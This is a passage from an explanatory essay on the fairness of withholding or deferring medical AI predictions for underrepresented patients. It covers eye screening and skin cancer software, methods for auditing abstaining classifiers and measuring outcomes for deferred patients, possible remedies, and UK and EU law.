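| Indian patients | 99.3% | 73% |
| Malay patients | 97.1% | 82% |
| Human graders | as low as 90% | 99% |

Graders who detect 90% of the patients who need a specialist would miss 100 of every 1,000. The software would miss 29 of every 1,000 Malay patients who need one, and no Chinese patients. Both groups are better off with the software, although it would miss more Malay patients than Chinese patients, a difference that didn't exist with the graders.

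Withholding the software from Malay patients because it is least accurate for them would leave 71 more of every 1,000 without a referral. A hospital could make this mistake without intending to treat anyone differently, simply by requiring 98% detection in every group. The software would fall short for Malay patients, who would go back to graders who might do worse. A fair rule for excluding a group has to compare the model with the care the group would otherwise get.

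The gain for Malay patients may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The 90% is the low end of the range for human graders, and Muyskens and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that graders and the software detect about the same number of cases. The main benefit would then be quicker and cheaper screening. The designers intended people to check the software's positive results, because it raises many more false alarms than graders do.

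Malay people are at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to a specialist for diabetic eye disease. If this were entirely because graders overlooked disease in Malay patients, replacing the graders with software would shrink the disparity. If it were entirely because fewer Malay patients attend screening, the software would not address the cause, and its slightly lower detection rate for Malay patients would reduce their share of referrals to about 7.1%. Muyskens and colleagues don't know how much each explanation contributes, but they name many possible barriers to attendance, including lost wages, language and distrust of doctors.

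They conclude that a biased tool can be permissible if it reduces the influence of existing bias, or if it brings a large enough benefit that all groups share, even unequally. They recommend combining the tool with efforts to make screening more accessible to Malay patients. They also consider the objection that it is disrespectful to use a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. They reply that many ordinary devices would then be disrespectful too, such as the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood and is often less accurate on dark skin. This shows that the problem is common, but a patient with a false reading could reasonably object to either device.

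Selective deployment doesn't meet the second of these standards, because the excluded group gets none of the benefit. Muyskens and colleagues say such a tool would be harder to justify, but might still be permissible if the benefit were important enough and the disadvantaged group received some kind of compensation. By this reasoning, the extra services that Vandersluis and Savulescu propose for excluded patients could help make selective deployment fair.

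### Adding a human check

The English health service faced a choice similar to the one about DermAssist and avoided excluding anyone. DERM is software that assesses photographs of suspicious skin marks. If it classifies a mark as benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist. NICE, which advises the health service on new technologies, allows hospitals to use DERM while they collect further evidence, but requires a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin.

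According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, has tested DERM mainly on Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 4. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that DERM has so far performed about as well on black and brown skin as it has overall. But these patients have fewer skin cancers and account for fewer cases, so the agency recommends a second read for them throughout the three years of evidence collection. The recommendation responds to a lack of evidence and doesn't assume that the software is worse for them.

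Patients with darker skin therefore get both the model and a person. Whether this is better or worse than the model alone depends on what the person does. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, evaluated a service in which dermatologists reviewed marks that DERM had classified as low risk. The dermatologists overturned 754 of the planned discharges (36%). Hospital dermatologists discharged 307 of these patients anyway. Seven had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

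The percentages imply that DERM would have discharged about 2,100 patients, so the second read found about one cancer for every 300 of them. It also kept more than a hundred people on the pathway for each cancer it found. Patients with darker skin who get this check have some extra protection, but also a greater chance of an unnecessary appointment. Light-skinned patients might reasonably ask why they don't get the check.

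Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that second reads place significant extra demand on specialists. The company has an interest in hospitals using its software without second reads, but reviewing every case would lose much of the time the software saves. Reviewing only the smaller group takes less of specialists' time, and each review adds evidence about how the software performs for that group.

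A second read can help only patients who reach the urgent pathway. A respondent in NICE's *consultation comments and responses* wrote that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another skin cancer) is on a non-urgent pathway, and that the resulting delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. NICE acknowledged the unmet need. A better referral system might help these patients more than a more accurate model would.

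### When a detector decides who is excluded

Patients can report their skin type and clinicians can see it, but Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise that many underrepresented groups are harder to define. A breast cancer model might lack data on trans women and very young women as well as men. Instead of relying on defined groups, a detector could check whether each patient's case is too unfamiliar for a prediction.

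A rule based on skin type excludes everyone with type VI skin, even if the condition in the photograph looks much the same on all skin. A good detector could let the model assess those cases and withhold predictions only for the others, so no patient would go without one merely because of their group.

However, Vandersluis and Savulescu's conditions are hard to meet when nobody has identified the excluded group. A hospital can tell people with type VI skin that the model lacks data on them and when this is likely to change. But when a detector rejects a patient's photograph, she and the hospital may not know whether the lighting was poor or people like her are missing from the data. Developers can't promise to collect more data from an unidentified group, and health services don't know which diagnoses their staff should practise.

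Case-by-case exclusion can also hide discrimination. A detector that never receives a patient's race can still reject most photographs of dark skin, and the hospital might not notice because skin colour isn't in any written rule. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that exclusion may raise legal problems even when the criteria affect a protected characteristic only indirectly. They think the law in many countries may favour releasing a model to everyone, even if this delays the release or harms people whom exclusion would have protected.

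Detectors also fail to exclude many of the people they should. If a hospital's detector did as badly as those that Li and colleagues tested, more than 600 of every 1,000 patients with unfamiliar cases would get a prediction that the hospital had meant to withhold. For these patients, selective deployment would be the same as expedited deployment. Goetz and colleagues demand that an expert clinician give excluded patients an equivalent standard of care, but that would not help these patients because nobody would know to refer them.

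Vandersluis and Savulescu make an exception when developers have no workable way to exclude the patients whom a model might harm. In that case, they favour delaying the model until it works reasonably well for underrepresented groups. Detectors often miss unfamiliar cases, so this exception could apply to many medical models. The case for delay is stronger for an app that people use alone at home than for a model whose predictions are all reviewed by a clinician, who may catch some of the errors.

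Google may already have used a form of case-by-case deferral in DermAssist, where it appears to have sent questionable images to a human specialist before users saw a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu like the idea, since patients would get an answer without arranging another appointment, and the specialist's answers could become new training data. But they compare it with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. If people decide most of the cases involving dark skin while users believe the software does, the public can't see that the model still doesn't work for everyone, and the company is under less pressure to improve it.

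## Measuring and improving outcomes for the people passed on

Whether selective deployment is fair depends largely on how the excluded patients fare with the people who take over their cases. Most reports on abstaining systems give only coverage and selective risk, which don't measure these patients' outcomes. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, points out that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) helps developers find out why a system falls short of ideal abstention, but acknowledges that its method doesn't control how anyone handles the deferred cases.

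Sometimes these cases are missing from the test data too. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, describes software that reads a company's records of a case, one source at a time, and names the reason for the outcome, or gives no reason if the evidence is too weak. Of 1,000 labelled cases, 162 passed an eligibility filter, and Wu used 33 of those for the evaluation. The filter had removed every case labelled "not determinable", the cases on which the software should abstain. Wu therefore makes no quantitative claim about the abstention mechanism.

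A hospital would have a similar problem if it tested its skin software only on marks with a biopsy result. The test would leave out every patient a dermatologist had reassured without a biopsy, including any whose melanoma was missed.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, keeps the indeterminate cases. A system must answer yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous, and gets credit only for the exact correct answer. The test can therefore show whether a system abstains on the right cases, but not what happens to those patients afterwards.

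### The counterfactual score

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define the counterfactual score as the average score a system would get if it had to answer every case:

ψ = E[S]

S is the score of the model's prediction on a case, even if the system withholds that prediction, and E is the average over all cases. If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ψ is the model's accuracy without abstention. In the invented clinic, the model is right on 95% of common cases and 75% of the cluster, so its counterfactual score is 93%.

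This score can differ a lot from accuracy on the answered cases. In one of Choe and colleagues' simulations, two systems were right on 86% and 81% of the cases they answered. If they had answered every case, the first would still have been right on 86%, but the second on only 74%. That difference matters to a hospital that might use the hidden predictions when no reviewer is available.

Anyone who can see the hidden predictions and the true answers can calculate the score directly. Choe and colleagues consider an outsider, such as an auditor, who sees only what the system reveals. The auditor can still estimate the score under two assumptions:

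- Among cases with the same features, the decision to abstain is unrelated to whether the prediction would have been right. This holds if the test cases are independent of the training data, because the system then has no information about their true answers.
- The system has at least a small chance of answering every kind of case.

The auditor can then use the answered cases to represent similar cases where the system abstained. Suppose the system answers a random 5% of the 1,000 cases in the cluster. The auditor sees about 50 predictions, each representing 20 cases. If 38 of the 50 predictions are right, the estimated accuracy for the cluster is 76%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

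Choe and colleagues combine this weighting with a statistical model that predicts the score from a case's features. In their simulations, the combination gave 95% confidence intervals about half as wide as those from weighting alone. With flexible statistical models, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

If the system always abstains on the cluster, the auditor has no data for estimating the model's accuracy there. The model might be right on all of those cases or none, so the clinic's counterfactual score could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. Collecting more cases wouldn't narrow this range. Many similarity rules create this situation.

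Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors and vendors agree on a minimum chance that the model answers each case, so that vendors would not have to reveal their whole model. In a hospital, the software could send the extra predictions this produces only to the auditor, so that no clinician would act on them.

The counterfactual score measures only the model's performance. To judge whether patients would have done better with the withheld predictions, a hospital also needs the error rate of the people who decided instead.

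### Comparing people with the hidden predictions

If the software stores the predictions it withholds, a hospital can later compare them with the clinicians' decisions on the same patients. Palomba and colleagues define the average effect of deferring as

effect = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on deferred cases

In the invented clinic, this is 85% − 75%, a gain of ten percentage points for the cluster. Accuracy over all patients rises by only one point, because only a tenth of them are in the cluster. Studies usually report the overall figure, which can make a large benefit or harm to a small group look negligible.

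The hospital also needs fewer patients when it has both answers for each one. Suppose clinicians are wrong on 20% of patients in the cluster and the model on 25%, and either the clinicians or the model, but not both, are right on 20%. The hospital would need just over 600 patients for a good chance of detecting the difference. If it compared the clinicians' results on one set of patients with the model's on another, it would need about 1,100 in each set.

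A hospital can also calculate the effect of deferral separately for each group of patients. When Palomba and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy on male patients' deferred cases by as much as 26 percentage points. The gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that deferral benefits men but not women, as Palomba and colleagues conclude, because the gain for women could still be real. To show that men benefit more, they would need to test the difference between the two gains.

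An auditor who lacks the hidden predictions can compare cases just below and just above the threshold. Suppose the system defers every case with a difficulty score above 0.80. Cases at 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the model decides the first and a person decides the second. If accuracy jumps from 80% to 86% at the threshold, deferring adds about six points there. This method, called regression discontinuity, can't estimate the effect for a cluster of cases far above the threshold. On real datasets, many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

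Neither method can show whether a hospital's clinicians have got worse since the system arrived. Both take the clinicians' current decisions as given, and Palomba and colleagues leave the effect of deferral on human behaviour to future work. To detect a decline, a hospital needs to know how clinicians did on similar cases before the system arrived, or how clinicians do at sites that don't have it yet. It should start collecting results before it switches the system on.

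### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether clinicians' error rate on a cluster has risen from 15% to 20%, as in the last row of the clinic example. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

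where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 0.15 and 0.20, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

A hospital that sees 100 such patients a year would need nine years of cases from before the change and nine from after it. With one year of each, it would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the rise, so a finding of "no significant change" would be almost no evidence against one. If older records already established the 15% baseline rate beyond doubt, the hospital would need about 430 new cases, which would still take more than four years.

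Large changes are easier to detect. Detecting a doubling of the error rate from 15% to 30% takes about 120 cases in each period, or a little over a year. All these numbers depend on the hospital eventually learning the true diagnosis of every patient, including those sent home without a test.

Pooling data can produce results sooner. Nine hospitals that each see 100 patients a year with the same rare condition would together have 900 cases within a year. A single hospital could instead pool nine related conditions, but that might hide a problem with one of them. If errors rise from 15% to 25% for one condition and stay the same for the other eight, the pooled error rate rises by only 1.1 percentage points.

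Statisticians can also use partial pooling, which combines a condition's own error rate with the average for related conditions. Suppose clinicians made 25 errors in 100 cases of one condition, related conditions average 16%, and their true rates typically differ from that average by about four points. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 21%. Such estimates are more accurate on average, but they can understate the error rate for a condition where it really is unusually high.

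Delay is easier to measure than accuracy, because the hospital doesn't have to establish the right diagnosis to know how long a patient waited. If waits average 30 days with a standard deviation of 20, about 63 patients in each period are enough to detect an increase of ten days. A cluster of 100 patients a year would reach that number in eight months, or somewhat longer if a few patients wait extremely long. The hospital should also count the patients who never got a decision, perhaps because they couldn't travel to a second appointment, since an error rate based on completed decisions leaves them out.

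### Remedies

A hospital can try to improve these patients' care without waiting nine years for proof. The evidence for the main remedies is mostly indirect, but some of them cost little.

| Remedy | Main cost | Reason to expect a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviewers | Specialists' time, and longer journeys for some patients | Specialists get more practice on rare cases |
| Reserved capacity and time limits | Staff who are sometimes idle | Queues grow steeply when staff are nearly always busy |
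| Asking for one missing item before deferring | A few minutes of staff time | Some cases are uncertain only because something is missing |
| Showing the prediction with its error rate for similar patients | Very little | Mixed results from experiments with warnings |
| Adding the decided cases to the data | Establishing and recording the right answer | Later patients may get a reliable prediction |

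Suppose specialists spend 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases in the invented cluster and err on 15% of them, while general clinicians would spend six minutes and err on 20%. Using specialists prevents 50 errors with 400 extra hours of work, or eight hours per error prevented. That may be worthwhile for melanoma but not for a mild rash. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this sort of comparison using break-even points for deferral that include both the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate.

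However, specialists who see only deferred cases may get a very uneven mix. In *Too Much of the Same*, three methods were set to defer about 10% of chest X-rays, and they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class, which made up 3% of the training images. In the user study, 226 people sorted 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into two types. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix. The researchers think these participants expected more variety and began to doubt their answers when the same type kept recurring. A hospital could tell its specialists what mix to expect, or add some ordinary cases to their lists, which would also keep them in practice. The galaxy task needed no expertise, though, so specialists might react differently.

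Reserving capacity for patients in sparse clusters protects them when the service is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that defers questions to a limited number of experts, so the penalty for deferring depends on how many questions are already waiting. A system that accounts for this penalty will defer less when the queue is long, and patients in a sparse cluster could then get the less accurate decision because they arrived at a busy time.

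Reserving some reviewers for these cases prevents this, but they have to be idle for part of the day to keep their queue short. A time limit is cheaper, but it helps only if the hospital does something useful when the limit expires, such as calling in another reviewer or transferring the case. If it released the withheld prediction instead, the patient would have waited and still received the output that the rule was meant to withhold.

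Asking for one more piece of information can avoid a deferral. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, proposes this for software that outlines organs and tumours in scans. The software could accept its outline, ask a clinician for one small correction, or defer the case. It should ask only if some permitted correction could lead to an acceptable outline, and otherwise defer at once.

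Suppose software that assesses photographs of skin defers 100 of them to a dermatologist, and 40 are blurred. A nurse retakes those in two minutes each, and the software can then assess 30 of them. This takes 80 minutes of the nurse's time and saves the dermatologist 180 minutes, at six minutes per review. The 30 patients also get an answer immediately. But a sharper photograph of a melanoma without pigment is still unlike the training photographs, so asking for one only delays the referral.

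The software therefore has to identify which problems a new photograph would solve. Zhu acknowledges that confidence estimates are least reliable on the rare cases where this matters most, and wants a small pilot to test the idea before any study with clinicians. Until then, a hospital could limit these requests to obvious defects, such as blur or a missing laboratory result, and to one per patient.

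Showing the withheld prediction is the easiest remedy, but people in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues did worse with a prediction and a warning than with the warning alone. The model's error rate for similar patients might help a clinician decide how much weight to give its prediction, although that rate is uncertain when there are few such patients. If the model was right on 9 of 12 similar cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. Displaying "right on 9 of 12 similar cases" is therefore more informative than displaying "75% accurate".

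Of these remedies, only adding the decided cases to the data could eventually make deferral unnecessary. It doesn't help the current patient, and the data accumulate slowly. A cluster of 100 cases a year has to supply both new training cases and separate test cases, and at least 59 test cases are needed if the hospital tolerates an error rate of up to 5%.

The answers also need to be right, because a model trained on a dermatologist's unverified opinion may learn the dermatologist's mistakes. Zhu suggests storing a correction for later use only if other readers would make the same one. This is sensible but doesn't catch mistakes they all share. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns the right answer only for the questions it defers, and only after an expert reaches them in the queue. A backlog that delays patients' decisions would therefore also delay improvements to the model.

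### Abstention or a warning under UK law

Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings, which they call "selective friction", to abstention, mainly for legal reasons. They apply British law to two examples, consumer credit and the risk that an offender will commit another crime.

Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it.

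Suppose a lender's threshold sends applicants from one ethnic group to manual review more often than others. Those applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this already counts as a disadvantage in law, so an applicant wouldn't have to show that the officer made the wrong decision. The lender would then have to show that abstaining was a proportionate way to reduce errors. That would be difficult if the lender could have recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups or shown the prediction with a warning instead.

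A warning has a legal advantage because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still has the information in the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues don't claim that warnings lead to better decisions. A loan officer may ignore the warning, or use it as an excuse to reject an applicant whom the model had tentatively approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage.

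In a 2016 case discussed by Sargeant and colleagues, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending risk score if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges sceptical enough, since judges can do little to evaluate the tool and the score can still influence them. They recommend that organisations record the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a warning or an abstention, and why the person agreed or disagreed with the prediction. These records would also supply much of the data needed to measure outcomes.

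Their argument against abstention is weaker in medicine. A loan officer can't predict the future any better than the model can, whereas a dermatologist can often settle the diagnosis with a biopsy. A hospital could therefore more easily justify abstention as a way to reduce errors, provided its patients actually get the biopsy.

Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to consider equality before and while they use a system. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a public hospital should check how often its software abstains for each protected group. This duty and the law on indirect discrimination give little protection to patients with a rare form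 of a disease if those patients are spread evenly across the protected groups.

### Whether European rules protect people whose cases are deferred

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows three exceptions, and one of the main safeguards is the right to have a person intervene. This right doesn't help someone whose case a person has already decided. A patient might argue that passing their case to a person was itself an automated decision, and that the wait of several months was a significant effect, but it isn't clear that a court would agree.

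Britain has loosened its version of these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make solely automated decisions that do not use special categories of personal data, such as health data, if they provide safeguards. These include information about the decision and the chance to contest it. Sargeant and colleagues point out that the safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. A lender could therefore owe less explanation to an applicant rejected by a loan officer than to one rejected by its software.

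The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

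Even then, these duties will mainly protect people from the system's outputs. They set no limit on how long a deferred patient may wait, and no standard for decisions a doctor makes without the software. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output, but when a system abstains there may be no output to explain. Deferred patients must still rely mostly on the law of medical negligence and discrimination. Tucker's proposal to treat exclusion as a harm in its own right would at least require organisations to identify these people, but organisations would also need to report how long those people waited and how often the decisions about them were wrong.
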